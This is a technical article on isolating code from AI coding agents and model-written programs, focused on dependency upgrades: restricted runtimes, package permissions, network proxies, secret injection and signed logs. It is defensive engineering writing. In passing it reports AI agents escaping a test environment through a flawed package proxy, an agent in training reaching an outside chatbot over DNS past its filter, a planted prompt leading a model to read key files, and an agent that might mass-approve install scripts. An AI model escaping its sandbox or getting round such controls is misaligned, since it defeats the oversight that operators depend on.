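### Sandboxes started in advance

A warm pool is a group of sandboxes that are already running when a request arrives. The harness takes one, uses it for a single task and destroys it, while the pool starts a replacement. The developer doesn't have to wait for a sandbox to start, and each task still gets a fresh environment. Brooker notes that Lambda can start its microVMs before requests arrive because this step is the same for every program.

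Idle sandboxes in the pool take up memory. A sudden rush of requests can also empty the pool, so later users have to wait for a normal start.

Some systems save time by reusing a sandbox instead. Readie can keep a container running so that packages and variables stay loaded for later commands in the same session. This helps within one task, but each command no longer starts in a fresh environment. A product's "warm" sandboxes may be unused or left over from earlier work, so it is worth checking which.

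### Current practice

Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, has a project called Agent Sandbox that is partly designed for code written by language models. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) uses it in a reference architecture, a design for others to adapt. Agent Sandbox provides templates that describe a sandbox, claims that request one, and warm pools that reduce the wait for one.

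The architecture's example configuration runs the sandbox under gVisor and identifies the image by its checksum. The image's file system is read-only, and the code can write only to a temporary workspace of up to 512 MB. The sandbox may use one processor core and 1 GB of memory, and it has no token for controlling Kubernetes.

These limits would suit a short script better than a software project. Some tests that Zheng and colleagues measured needed up to 4 GB of memory, and a large project's packages might not fit in the workspace. The example also sets no time limit, so whatever starts the sandbox has to stop any command that doesn't finish on its own.

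How much a team has to install depends on its cloud provider. Google's Kubernetes service offers a managed version of Agent Sandbox with gVisor, and Microsoft's offers managed Kata virtual machines. On Amazon's Kubernetes service, a team has to install and update gVisor or Kata itself. Podala Narasimha acknowledges not having measured how well the design stops attacks or how much it slows work.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, similarly separates the harness from the environment that runs commands, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution*. Credentials can then stay with the harness, where code written by the model can't read them. Developers specify which files to mount and which folders hold the results, and they can use their own sandbox or one of seven outside services.

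The toolkit also stores the agent's state outside the sandbox, so if a container fails, the agent can continue in a new one from the last saved point. This makes it easier to treat sandboxes as disposable. But the saved state needs the same care as any other snapshot, because it may contain files that a malicious package changed before the failure.

### Calls from a running product

Production systems can use the same life cycle. Suppose a company offers a feature that answers questions about a customer's spreadsheet. For each question, a model writes a short program, and the company's service runs it in a new sandbox. The service gives the sandbox only that spreadsheet and keeps its database password outside. After the program returns a chart or a table, the service deletes the sandbox.

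A fresh sandbox matters more here than on a laptop because consecutive requests may come from different customers. If customers shared a sandbox, one customer's program might find another's data. For this reason, Podala Narasimha recommends a separate sandbox for each session. A session can include several questions from the same person, which avoids reloading the spreadsheet for each one.

Start-up time also matters more, because a customer is waiting. A few seconds may be acceptable for a long analysis but not for a small correction to a chart. Snapshots and warm pools are therefore probably most useful in production, where many calls need the same packages. The company can prepare and test one image, then use it for every call. Installing packages during a call would be slower and could bring in an untested release.

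A sandbox for each call protects only against code that runs inside it. If the company's main service also uses webclient, a malicious release could read the database password from that service, even when every program the model writes runs in its own microVM.

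## Restricted language runtimes and permissions for single packages

A restricted runtime is an interpreter or virtual machine for a programming language in which code starts with no access to files, the network or other programs, and can use only the functions its operator provides. By contrast, a container or a virtual machine that runs an operating system gives code a nearly complete system and then limits what that system can reach.

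### One function and nothing else

Take the company whose customers ask questions about their spreadsheets. A customer wants to know how much money is still owed, and the model writes this program:

```python
total = 0
for row in read_rows("orders"):
    if row["paid"] == "no":
        total = total + row["amount"]
total
```

The company's service runs the program in a restricted interpreter and supplies one function, `read_rows`. When the program calls it, the interpreter pauses the program and passes the name "orders" to the service. The service checks that this customer has a sheet with that name, fetches the rows with its own database password and returns them. The program adds up the unpaid amounts and never has access to the password or the database.

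If a planted instruction had led the model to add a line that opens a file of keys, the program would have stopped with an error, because this interpreter has no function for opening files. Nobody needs to know about the file in advance or write a rule to protect it. By contrast, the default sandboxes of Codex and Claude Code leave most files readable until someone blocks access to them.

Much of the risk is now in the supplied function. If `read_rows` accepted any customer's sheet, the generated code could read another customer's data. The service also needs limits on time and memory, since a program with no access to anything can still loop forever.

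### Four ways to build one

WebAssembly is an instruction format that compilers can produce from languages such as C and Rust. A WebAssembly program keeps its data in one block of memory, and every address it uses is a position in that block. If the block is 1 MB and the program tries to read byte 2,000,000, the runtime stops it. The format has no instruction for opening a file or a network connection, so the program can affect the outside world only through functions it imports from its host. In the spreadsheet example, `read_rows` could be the only import.

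A JavaScript isolate is a separate instance of a JavaScript engine with its own memory for objects. JavaScript can calculate and handle text by itself, but it can reach files and networks only through functions that the host program chooses to provide. Cloudflare runs its customers' code in isolates. Many isolates can share one process, which lets them start with little overhead, but a flaw in the engine could then expose one customer's data to another.

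Deno, a runtime for JavaScript and TypeScript, limits what a program can do through permission flags. The command `deno run --allow-read=data report.ts` lets `report.ts` read the data folder but not write files, use the network or start other programs. Deno's built-in functions check these permissions before they make a system call. Node.js, the most widely used JavaScript runtime outside browsers, has similar flags, but they are off by default. Its developers intend them to catch mistakes by trusted code and don't promise protection against malicious code.

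A restricted Python interpreter runs only part of the language. Monty, from the company Pydantic, is a new interpreter written in Rust, so its developers choose what to add instead of having to find and remove everything dangerous in the standard interpreter. In *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, Willison (2026) ran Monty inside WebAssembly, which adds a second boundary around it.

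All four have trouble running software written for an ordinary computer. Many packages include native extensions, which are compiled code that the processor runs directly, and some start subprocesses.

| Runtime | Native extensions | Subprocesses | Ordinary package installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAssembly | Need a version compiled for WebAssembly | Normally unavailable | Fails for many packages with compiled parts |
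| JavaScript isolate | Normally unavailable | Normally unavailable | Developers usually bundle packages beforehand, and some expect missing functions |
| Deno or Node.js with flags | Work if allowed, but can ignore the other limits | Work if allowed, but can ignore the other limits | Mostly works, with extra permissions for some packages |
| Restricted Python | Unavailable | Unavailable | Mostly fails, because packages use the full language |

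Deno's permission flags cause the fewest compatibility problems but leave the largest security gap. Deno checks only the requests that go through its own functions, and a subprocess makes its own system calls, so an operator who lets a program start any other program gives up most of the protection.

Installing webclient 3 would fail quickly in the stricter runtimes because the package manager starts other programs and the install script in bits may need a compiler. These runtimes are much better suited to short programs that a model writes to answer one question than to dependency upgrades.

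### Filtering a full language

An easier approach is to run ordinary Python or JavaScript with a filter in the same process that blocks dangerous functions. This has a poor record because a full language usually offers many routes to the same function, and an attacker needs only one that the filter misses. Objects hold references to other objects, programs can construct names while they run, and code can even replace built-in functions that the filter uses.

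Python once had a built-in restricted mode, which its developers disabled in 2003 because of security holes they could not readily fix. In *NodeShield*, Cornelissen and Balliu (2025) collected 29 published JavaScript sandbox escapes, more than half of them from bug reports about a single library, vm2. When they tried all 29 on an earlier tool for restricting packages, 11 worked.

Enforcement has repeatedly failed when it shares memory with the untrusted code it is meant to contain. WebAssembly programs can also run in the same process as their host, but they can't address memory outside their own block, so they have far fewer ways to break out.

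### Sending an agent's commands to an outside sandbox

A coding agent needs compilers, package managers and subprocesses, so it can't do its usual work in an interpreter like Monty. In November 2026, Prime Radiant, an AI research lab, released three prototypes that give an existing agent a complete Linux system instead. One of them runs that system inside WebAssembly.

Willison demonstrates it with Pi, a small coding agent. The user starts a sandbox server in the project folder and chooses which folders the sandbox can access and whether it can change them. The user then starts Pi with its built-in tools turned off and an extension that sends commands to the server. The model still produces ordinary shell commands, but the sandbox runs them and returns the output. When Willison asks for the name of the operating system, the answer is Linux, even though Pi is running on a Mac.

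When Pi's built-in tools are turned off, it also has to read and change files through the sandbox, whereas Claude Code's file tools work outside Claude Code's sandbox.

The WebAssembly prototype runs Alpine Linux, a small version of Linux, on v86, a program that emulates an entire PC. This avoids the compatibility problems in the table because native extensions and subprocesses also run on the emulated PC and don't have to be compiled for WebAssembly. Emulating the processor in software probably makes code run more slowly. The emulated processor is also 32-bit, so a package that offers its compiled parts only for 64-bit machines won't work.

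The other two prototypes use Apple's container software and QEMU, a program for running virtual machines. All three accept commands in the same format, so a user can switch sandboxes and keep the same agent. Claude Code and Codex also work with them but take more setup than Pi. None of the sandboxes has network access by default, so the user would have to allow the registry's address before installing webclient 3.

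### An upgrade keeps its old permissions

All of these limits apply to a whole program. If the company's service needs the network, every package in it can use the network, including parser, which only turns text into data. Package-level permissions instead give each package its own rights within the program.

Suppose parser 1.4.1 never uses files or the network and has no rights to either. After the upgrade, parser 2.0.3 inherits the same restrictions. If an attacker has added code that steals keys, that code fails when it tries to load the functions for reading files. A legitimate new feature that needs files would also fail until someone approved the change. The bits package is new to the project and has no earlier version to inherit rights from, so someone has to decide what it may do.

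Researchers have built systems that restrict individual packages in JavaScript and Java. *Containing Malicious Package Updates in npm with a Lightweight Permission System* (Ferreira, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a modified Node.js that checks what each package imports. Cornelissen and Balliu's NodeShield works with an unmodified Node.js. For Java, Amusuo, Robinson and colleagues (2023) present ZTD-Java in *ZTDJAVA*.

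| System | Attacks contained | Compatible software | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | 3 of 3 malicious updates | 20 of 20 applications | 0.2% on average |
| NodeShield | 66 of 67 malicious samples | 83 of 86 packages and applications | Less than 1 ms per web request, but much slower starts |
| ZTD-Java | Exploits of 15 of 15 accidental flaws | 16 of 16 applications | 2.9% at most |

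The attacks differ too much to rank the systems by these results. ZTD-Java's tests used legitimate packages with flaws, while the tests of the two JavaScript systems used malicious packages.

### Few upgrades need new rights

Refusing new permissions by default is practical only if legitimate upgrades rarely need them. Ferreira and colleagues followed 100 popular npm packages and all their dependencies through 2018. Only 27 of 5,042 updates, about 0.5 percent, needed more permissions than the previous version. A request for new permissions is therefore a useful warning for anyone reviewing an upgrade.

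The system has separate permissions for files, the network and processes, plus one called "all". A package needs "all" if it generates code as it runs or alters JavaScript's built-in objects, because it could use either ability to get around the checks. Of roughly 604,000 npm packages, 31.9 percent needed no permissions and 58.7 percent needed "all".

Nearly two thirds of the packages in that second group needed "all" only because of their dependencies. Ferreira and colleagues require a package to have at least the permissions of every package it imports, so that it can't use a more privileged package to do forbidden work. The rule is easy to understand, but it spreads permissions widely. In the 20 applications they studied, 86 percent of updates were to packages that already had "all", so the system would not have restricted them.

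NodeShield gives each package only the rights that its own code needs. It copies the project and runs each file in a separate JavaScript context, which contains only the functions that the file's package may use. The rights fall into seven groups, including files, the network, commands and native extensions. A package may import only the dependencies listed for it. It can still call a more privileged dependency, so NodeShield shows the reviewer the combined rights of a package and everything it uses.

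### What NodeShield's results depend on

The figure of 66 out of 67 counts attacks that NodeShield could have prevented. The samples came from 46 packages. Only nine of these were malicious updates to existing packages, for which NodeShield used the rights of the previous version. The other 37 were malicious from the start, so NodeShield derived their rights from the malicious code. It would have stopped some of those attacks only if a reviewer had noticed that a package had more rights than its purpose called for.

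The only failure was an update to node-ipc, whose previous version already used both files and the network. A rule that carries over a package's old rights cannot stop an attack that needs only those rights. An attacker who expects this defense would do best to take over a package that already has the rights the attack needs, such as node-ipc or webclient, rather than parser. Attackers compromised node-ipc again in May 2026.

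NodeShield barely slowed web requests, but it used much more memory. One test server grew from 175 MB to 614 MB. A command-line program that normally finished in 256 milliseconds took 1,367 milliseconds, because NodeShield does most of its work at startup. This delay matters little for a server that runs for weeks, but it would add up for an agent that starts dozens of short programs. *You Can Run But You Can't Hide* (2023) describes another system for Node.js, with a smaller startup delay of 198 milliseconds. That system doesn't apply its rules to the newer of JavaScript's two module formats.

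NodeShield can also block legitimate operations. In 24 harmless applications, it flagged 18 accesses that it should have allowed and handled at least 387 correctly. The test runs used only 15 percent of the applications' code on average, so longer use would probably reveal more false alarms. A team can begin in a mode that only records violations, but that mode would not restrict a malicious package.

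### ZTD-Java and the call stack

ZTD-Java deals differently with packages that borrow each other's rights. When parser asks a logging package to write a file, Java's call stack, the list of functions waiting for one another to finish, contains functions from both packages. ZTD-Java allows the write only if every package on the stack has permission. Parser may have an indirect permission, which lets it write the file through the logging package but not directly.

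To make these checks, ZTD-Java changes four of Java's core classes as they load. These classes handle file reads, file writes, network connections and new processes. If a package starts a new thread (a separate line of work within the program), ZTD-Java also checks the packages that were on the stack when the thread began.

Rules can cover a whole type of access or only particular files, commands and network addresses. Amusuo and colleagues examined 118 serious flaws in popular Java packages, and 55 could give an attacker access to files, the network or shell commands. Denying the package an entire type of access would have been enough to block 32 of these. In the other 23, the package legitimately used that type of access, so a rule would have to list the files or addresses it needed.

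One of the flaws the researchers tested was in Log4j, a widely used logging package. The flaw, which became public in 2021, let outsiders run their own code on other people's servers. A logging package has to write log files but doesn't normally need to start shell commands. ZTD-Java blocked the attack in a small test program and in all three real applications where the researchers tried it.

ZTD-Java generates the rules by recording what each package does during the application's tests, so nobody has to write them by hand. In nine applications with 103 packages in total, 46 packages contained code that could access files, but during the tests only four read a file and one wrote to a file. The recorded rules are therefore short, but they omit any behavior the tests don't trigger. A monthly report that no test covers might fail the first time it runs in production. A team can avoid this by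 having ZTD-Java send an alert instead of blocking the action, but then it wouldn't block an attack either.

For an upgrade, the rules should come from a recording of the old version's behavior, with any additions approved separately. If the team starts recording after installing a malicious release, any theft of keys during the tests becomes permitted behavior for the package.

ZTD-Java added less than 1 percent to the running time of 13 of the 16 applications. Java's own Security Manager, an older system that checks many more operations, made the programming tool Eclipse take three times as long. Oracle's Java developers deprecated the Security Manager in 2021, and Amusuo and colleagues cite its slowness, rigid permissions and lack of use as reasons.

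### Python, and checks that share a process

*Threadbox* (2025) assigns permissions to single Python functions instead of whole packages. In its example, a web application uses PyYAML, a package for reading settings files. A developer names the function that handles a request and runs it in a learning mode to find out which permissions it needs. Threadbox can then contain a vulnerable package without a separate process for every request.

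*Pyronia* (2019) relies on developers to write the rules in one central file. The rules list the files, devices and network addresses that each library function may use, and Pyronia blocks access to anything else. It needs changes to the operating system as well as the language runtime, which makes it harder to adopt than a tool that a team can add to one project.

All these systems run the packages they restrict in the same program as the code they protect, an arrangement with a poor record. NodeShield stopped 27 of the 29 published escape methods, more than the earlier tool did. The other two only altered objects that packages share, a kind of attack Cornelissen and Balliu had excluded from the start. But the test covered only known methods, so it doesn't show how NodeShield would fare against new ones. NodeShield also builds on Node's vm module, which Node's documentation warns against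 using for untrusted code.

Native extensions and subprocesses can also bypass NodeShield's checks, and native code can bypass those in ZTD-Java. Permission to load an extension or run a command should therefore count as permission to do almost anything the program can do. Install scripts are another problem because they don't have to be in JavaScript. Cornelissen and Balliu tested only five attacks that run during installation, and recommend separate tools for controlling install scripts. If a team also runs the whole program in a container or microVM, a package that escapes its own limits must still escape the container or microVM to reach the host.

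## Network access, package proxies and credentials

Cutting off the network keeps stolen keys from leaving a sandbox, but it also stops `npm install`. The install script in `bits` can also use any route the developer opens to download `webclient` 3.

### Four ways to supply packages

The strictest option is to keep the network off and supply packages beforehand in the sandbox's image or a cache. This suits test runs, which usually need no downloads. A team can also download an upgrade with install scripts turned off, disconnect the sandbox, and then run the scripts. Scripts that try to download something will fail.

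An allowlist limits the sandbox to certain domains, such as registry.npmjs.org. It takes a minute to set up, but it lets the sandbox download any package on the registry, including a malicious one published five minutes ago.

A package proxy gives the sandbox a single place to download packages from. The proxy fetches packages from the public registry and passes them on, so a company can apply its rules there, such as refusing any release less than three days old. The proxy can also hold the token for a private registry, so the sandbox doesn't need it.

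A pre-filled local mirror stores packages that someone chose in advance and never fetches anything at a sandbox's request. The upgrade to webclient 3 has to wait until someone adds webclient, parser, retry, compress and bits to the mirror. If the public registry removes a malicious release, any copy in the mirror stays there until someone deletes it.

| Arrangement | Can the sandbox install webclient 3? | Where could stolen data go during the run? | Main upkeep |
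|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Only if the packages are already inside | Nowhere | Preparing images or caches |
| Allowlist | Yes | Any permitted domain that accepts data | Keeping the list short |
| Package proxy | Yes, if the proxy's rules accept the release | To the proxy, and further if it relays requests or has a flaw | Patching and monitoring the proxy |
| Pre-filled mirror | Only after someone adds every package | To the mirror, if it accepts uploads or has a flaw | Adding and removing releases |

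A package proxy is probably the best compromise for most teams that upgrade packages often. A mirror makes more sense for production builds, where a few days' delay matters less than knowing exactly which packages can get in.

Allowlists tend to grow because each failed command gives developers a reason to add another domain. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃* (2026), a Japanese report on a post by the container company Docker, relays Docker's warning that blocking everything except a long list of domains is closer to allowing everything than it looks.

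### One request through a filtering proxy

A filtering proxy is a program outside the sandbox that checks each outgoing connection. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes one in detail, as part of an open-source sandbox of the same name that runs each job in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. The microVM can communicate only through a few channels to the host, one of which leads to the proxy.

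Suppose npm, running in this sandbox, needs the list of webclient's versions. It sends the proxy a request to connect to registry.npmjs.org. A program would normally look up the name's numerical address first, using the domain name system (DNS), but nothing in this sandbox can make DNS queries. The proxy finds the name on its allowlist and looks up the address on the host.

Next the proxy checks the address. It refuses any address that belongs to the host or a private network, even if the name is on the allowlist. It also refuses the metadata addresses from which a cloud server can obtain its own credentials. If the address passes, the proxy queries a separate program, the signer, which applies its policy to decide whether to allow the connection and signs the decision.

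The proxy then connects to the address it checked. If it looked up the name again, whoever controls the domain could return a different address and redirect the connection. Before forwarding any data, the proxy checks that npm's encrypted connection names the same server that npm requested. The download then passes through the proxy, which adds the outcome to the record. Because the traffic is encrypted, by default the proxy can detect that npm contacted the registry but not which package it fetched.

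When an install script tries to reach an unfamiliar server, the proxy doesn't look up the server's name at first, because a script can put stolen data in the name and the lookup would reveal it to whoever runs that domain. If the signer doesn't object, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it, and nothing inside the sandbox can give that approval.

Name lookups (DNS) are easy to overlook when filtering network access. Docker's sandbox for coding agents once applied its allowlist to web requests but not to name lookups, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), the official record, lists versions from 0.13.0 up to 0.33.0 as affected. Ghosh also cites OpenAI's September 2026 report that an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, which its network filter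 didn't cover.

### One domain, several uses

Developers usually add a domain to an allowlist for one purpose, such as downloading packages. The rule applies to the whole domain, so it also permits everything else the site offers.

Many projects download code from GitHub, but anyone with an account can also upload to it, so allowing access to GitHub can give malware a place to send stolen data. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool distributed through npm. @IT's *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策* (2026) explains that the malware used the victim's logged-in GitHub session to create a public repository and upload the stolen data there. An allowlist that included GitHub would not have stopped the upload. The article reports 2,349 leaked secrets from 1,079 repositories.

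npm accepts new packages at the same address that serves downloads, while PyPI has a separate address for uploads. Ghosh's ready-made list of allowed addresses for PyPI contains only the two needed for downloads, so it leaves out the usual upload address. Publishing to npm requires a token, but removing the developer's token from the sandbox doesn't prevent uploads, because an attacker's code can use a token from the attacker's own account.

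Some sites on the allowlist fetch content from other sites. For example, the public proxy for Go packages downloads a package from whatever server the package's name points to, so a request to the proxy can carry data to a server that isn't on the allowlist. The only remedy Ghosh knows of is a shorter allowlist.

More precise rules help with some of this. Docker (2026) documents network rules that can match the path and query of a web address as well as the domain, so a team could permit only the parts of a site that an install needs. But the path is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt the traffic to read it. To do this, it presents its own certificate, which the sandbox must trust, and some programs refuse any certificate except the real server's. Tracekit Box therefore decrypts only some connections by default, though users can have it inspect all of them.

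Network rules can't separate every good request from every bad one, because the sender chooses some of the text in a package request and can use it to send out a small amount of data. Blocking uploads makes it much harder to steal a whole project, but a key is short enough to fit in a package request.

Domain rules can also go wrong when a permitted site and a forbidden one share an IP address. This is common with large hosting companies, which serve many sites from the same machines. Docker added an explanation of this limit to its help text in version 0.54.0.

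### The package proxy is part of the boundary

A flawed package proxy can let code out of the sandbox, even though using a proxy seems to avoid the trouble with domains by letting the sandbox talk only to a server that the company runs. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had left their test environment through a flawed package proxy that they were allowed to reach.

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that people writing an allowlist should consider what each permitted service can reach, as well as what data could leave through it, which is what they usually consider. If code in the sandbox takes over a service, it gains that service's connections, so every permitted service is part of the sandbox's boundary and has to withstand the same attacks as the sandbox itself.

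GitLab recommends four measures:

- Block the proxy's administrative functions, since a program that only downloads packages never needs them.
- Let the proxy contact only the registries it serves, not the whole internet.
- Watch for unusual traffic. Normal installs involve short connections and small downloads that mostly succeed, so a large outward transfer should stand out.
- Protect any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were open to the internet.

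The second measure may be the most valuable because it still limits the damage after the proxy has failed. An attacker who takes over a proxy that can contact only npm's registry gains little more access than the sandbox would have had with an ordinary allowlist. A pre-filled mirror can run with no outside connection if a separate machine adds the packages. The mirror still needs patching, because code in one sandbox could exploit a flaw in it to plant a package that all the others then install.

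GitLab points out that the same problem affects ordinary build servers, which also run untrusted code and restrict it to a list of permitted network destinations. Many companies set up their package proxies to save time and bandwidth, so they may never have tested them against hostile code from inside.

### Using a key without holding it

An upgrade sometimes needs a credential, for instance to download a private package from the company's GitHub account. Even if network access is limited, code running in the sandbox could send a credential kept there to any permitted site that accepts data.

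Secret injection keeps credentials outside the sandbox. In Ghosh's system, the developer stores a GitHub token on the host and specifies which servers may receive it. Inside the sandbox, the setting that would normally contain the token contains a meaningless placeholder. npm puts the placeholder in the authorization header, the part of a web request that identifies the sender. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to GitHub.

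The proxy replaces the placeholder with the token only in that header and only for the servers the developer named. On connections it can read, it blocks requests that contain the placeholder anywhere else, and it removes the token from replies in case a server repeats it. On connections it can't read, a script may be able to send the placeholder out, but it is useless to whoever receives it.

Tracekit Box also tries to keep copies of the key out of the sandbox. It omits .env files and other common credential files when it copies the project in, and it will not start if the remaining files contain the key's value.

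Daytona, which rents out sandboxes for agents, had a security flaw that secret injection is meant to prevent. According to Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026), its software kept an account credential in the memory of a process inside the sandbox. The standard image also let any user become an administrator without a password, so anyone who could run commands there could read the credential and impersonate the account's owner. Daytona fixed the flaw in April 2026, on the day a researcher reported it.

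Replacing a key after a leak is often too slow. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published container images with decoy keys hidden in them. Attackers used the Amazon cloud keys in the first 100 images after a median of 51 seconds, and had tried all of them within 15 minutes. Bots search public images constantly, so a key stolen from a private sandbox might remain unused for longer. The result is still a good reason not to save a key in an image or snapshot that someone might publish.

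### Borrowed powers

Secret injection hides the token from code in the sandbox but doesn't stop that code from using it. The install script in the bits package can send GitHub a request containing the placeholder, and the proxy will add the real token because it can't distinguish the script's requests from the agent's. If the token permits creating public repositories, the script could publish the company's source code in one, much as the Nx malware did.

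Docker's sandbox lets an agent run `git push` without a copy of the developer's SSH key. @IT explains that a program on the host holds the key and answers login requests sent through a channel from the sandbox. Malicious code can use the same channel while it runs. To limit this, Docker blocks SSH connections unless a network rule names both the address and the port.

This access normally ends when the sandbox does, which is an improvement over a stolen key, which works until someone revokes it. But a token with broad rights may be able to create more keys or add a user to an account, and those changes outlast the sandbox.

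The best remedy is a key with fewer permissions. A token that can only read one repository is enough to download a private package and can't publish anything. Many installs need no key at all, so the harness can supply one only for the command that requires it. In the second part of the Stony Brook experiment, some of the decoy keys for OpenAI and Anthropic had restricted permissions. Attackers never used those to run models, although they emptied the accounts behind the unrestricted keys. The researchers think the bots can tell the two kinds apart, according to Help Net Security.

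### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

Secret injection also depends on the proxy sending the key to the right place. Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for coding agents, runs each agent in a microVM and adds keys from the host. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found a way for an attacker to get a key even though the microVM worked as intended. Docker fixed the flaw on November 30, 2026, in version 0.55.0.

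The flaw involved kits, which are packaged agent configurations that developers can get from other people. A kit specifies which service's key the agent needs and which domains should receive it. When a developer approved the service and domains, Docker Sandboxes recorded both. But on later requests, it checked only that the developer had approved the service, and used whatever domains the current version of the kit contained instead of the recorded ones.

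A new version of the kit could therefore redirect the key without a new prompt. Kennedy tested this with a dummy key and a kit approved only for Anthropic's server. After he replaced the kit with a version that named a test server on his own machine, the proxy sent the dummy key there.

A fresh sandbox for every run would not have helped, because Docker Sandboxes stored the approval on the host, where it remained after the sandbox was deleted. The allowlist would not have helped either, since Kennedy found that a malicious kit could add its own server to the list without a prompt. The log showed only that the product had allowed the connection, not that the proxy had added a key.

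The mistake is like approving the webclient range ^3.0.0 instead of a specific release. Kits therefore need the same care as other dependencies, including a fixed version and a review of each change.

The flaw was present for about eleven weeks, starting with Docker's release of version 0.43.0 on September 15. Thirteen built-in services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Google, shared the faulty code, though Kennedy tested only Anthropic's. No attacks had been reported when the news came out. Kennedy rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 6.9 on a newer version, where Docker rated it 5.6. The two newer scores differ on whether to count harm to the account that the key unlocks. That harm is most of the danger for a developer whose GitHub token can change every repository they work on.

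According to PCQuest (2026), version 0.55.0 enforces the approved destinations. The outlet advises developers to install it, review the permissions of their kits and replace any key that may have leaked. Docker Sandboxes shares stored keys among all of a machine's sandboxes by default, so one leaked key can affect a lot of work.

### A signed record of outbound decisions

The incomplete log in Docker's case would have made a theft hard to investigate. Docker began recording the outcome of each permitted network connection in July, with version 0.37.0 (Docker, 2026). But any person or program that can edit an ordinary log could falsify it.

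Ghosh designed Tracekit Box to produce a record that others can check. The signer, which the sandbox can't reach, decides whether to allow each command sent from the host, each outgoing connection and each file that the developer copies back into the project. It signs every decision, and checksums link the records in order. Anyone with the exported file can then detect changes made to a record after it was signed. If the signer stops responding, Tracekit Box refuses all further commands and connections so that none go unrecorded.

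One published example contains 102 signed records from a manual session, including 46 decisions, 7 about commands and 39 about connections. The person running the session installed a Python package, tried to reach a site that wasn't on the allowlist and a cloud metadata address, and used a GitHub token. The connection to the unlisted site failed because nobody approved it, and the proxy refused the metadata address outright. The record includes the token's name and the server that received it, but not its value.

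The signer's standard rules flagged all 39 connections as noteworthy and then allowed them. A warning on every connection doesn't help a reviewer find a suspicious one, so a team would have to adjust the rules before relying on them.

In automated tests on a real machine, Tracekit Box passed all 13 checks in 28.5 seconds, including the time to download an image and start the microVM. The checks included installing a package from PyPI, blocking an attempt to misuse a placeholder, and verifying the final record. Each check covers only one example of an attack.

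Ghosh also used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of odd or malformed inputs to expose errors. The 15 fuzzing tests found nine faults, six of them in the proxy, and Ghosh has fixed them all. The most serious could have sent a real key to the wrong site while the record listed only the approved one, which is similar to what went wrong at Docker. A signature would not have revealed the fault, because the false record would still have passed verification.

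Nobody has published a test in which a capable agent tries to escape Tracekit Box, and Ghosh hasn't measured how much the proxy and signer slow normal work. In all the published examples, the signer ran under the same user account as the rest of the system, so another program in that account, though not the agent, could have forged a record.

The record is most useful for spotting destinations that an upgrade shouldn't need. If webclient 2 contacted only the registry during installation and webclient 3 also tries to contact an unknown server, the difference is easy to see. The record is much less useful when the team expects the destination. If the install script in bits used the GitHub token to upload the project's source code, the record would show only a permitted connection to GitHub and an approved use of the token.

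## Testing and releasing a dependency upgrade through sandboxes

An upgrade needs a network connection to download packages, permission to run their code, and sometimes credentials. It never needs all three at once, but a package manager on a developer's laptop usually has them all. A team can split the upgrade into steps and run each in its own sandbox, so that new code never has both credentials to steal and a way to send them out. For coding agents, Nesbitt recommends the most important split, which is to give the package manager network access while it downloads and run everything afterward without network access or credentials.

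### One upgrade in seven steps

The table extends that idea to the whole upgrade from webclient 2.3.0 to webclient 3.

| Step | Does new package code run? | Network | Secrets | Can write to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Resolve versions | No | Package proxy | None | The lockfile |
| 2. Download and check | No | Package proxy | None | A package cache |
| 3. Install with scripts off | No | None | None | The folder of installed packages |
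| 4. Build | Yes | None | None | A folder for the finished program |
| 5. Test | Yes | None | None | A temporary folder |
| 6. Compare with the old version | Yes | None, but the sandbox records attempts | Fake keys only | A temporary folder |
| 7. Release | No | The company's image store | The key for publishing images | The image store |

If a package comes from a private registry, the proxy can add the token in the first two steps.

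Resolving versions has sometimes run packages' code, though it should only involve reading information about them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that a package fetched from a Git repository could include a settings file that changed which program npm ran as Git, even with install scripts off. npm 12 therefore refuses packages from Git repositories and arbitrary web addresses unless the developer allows them. Python's pip can avoid running a source package's build code by accepting only wheels, but this option is off by default.

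The first step produces a new lockfile, which shows that the upgrade adds the packages compress and bits. This is a good time for a person to review the lockfile, because none of the new code has run yet.

In the second step, the package manager downloads the files named in the lockfile and checks their checksums. In the third step, it unpacks them from the cache, so it no longer needs the network. The install script in bits doesn't run yet.

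If bits has to compile a component, its script runs in the fourth step. npm supports this order, since a developer can approve a script after the installation and then run it with `npm rebuild`. The script can use the compiler, but the sandbox contains no keys and has no network access. If a legitimate script needs to download a ready-made component, the team has to add that component to the cache first.

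The tests run on a read-only copy of the finished program. Otherwise, a malicious package could do nothing harmful during the build and then alter the program while the tests run. If the tests need a database, the harness can start a temporary one with invented data inside the same sandbox.

In the last step, the harness packs the program from step 4 into an image and records the image's checksum. The publishing key is present only in this step, when no package code runs. Production then runs the image with that checksum and installs nothing itself.

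Build tools remain a risk under this procedure. A malicious build tool can insert code into the finished program in step 4, and the team will then release the same program it tested, with that code included.

### Install scripts are off by default in npm and pnpm

According to the technical blogger Robert, npm ran the install scripts of any package for sixteen years, until version 12 came out on July 8, 2026. Another JavaScript package manager, pnpm, had stopped doing so in January 2025. Both still run scripts that the developer approves, and npm still runs the project's own scripts.

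npm records approvals in the project's manifest, and GitHub advises developers to commit them along with the rest of the project. This means that an agent with permission to edit the manifest can also approve install scripts. npm even has a command that approves all of them at once. An agent may well use it to repair a failed build, so a reviewer should treat a new approval as carefully as a new dependency.

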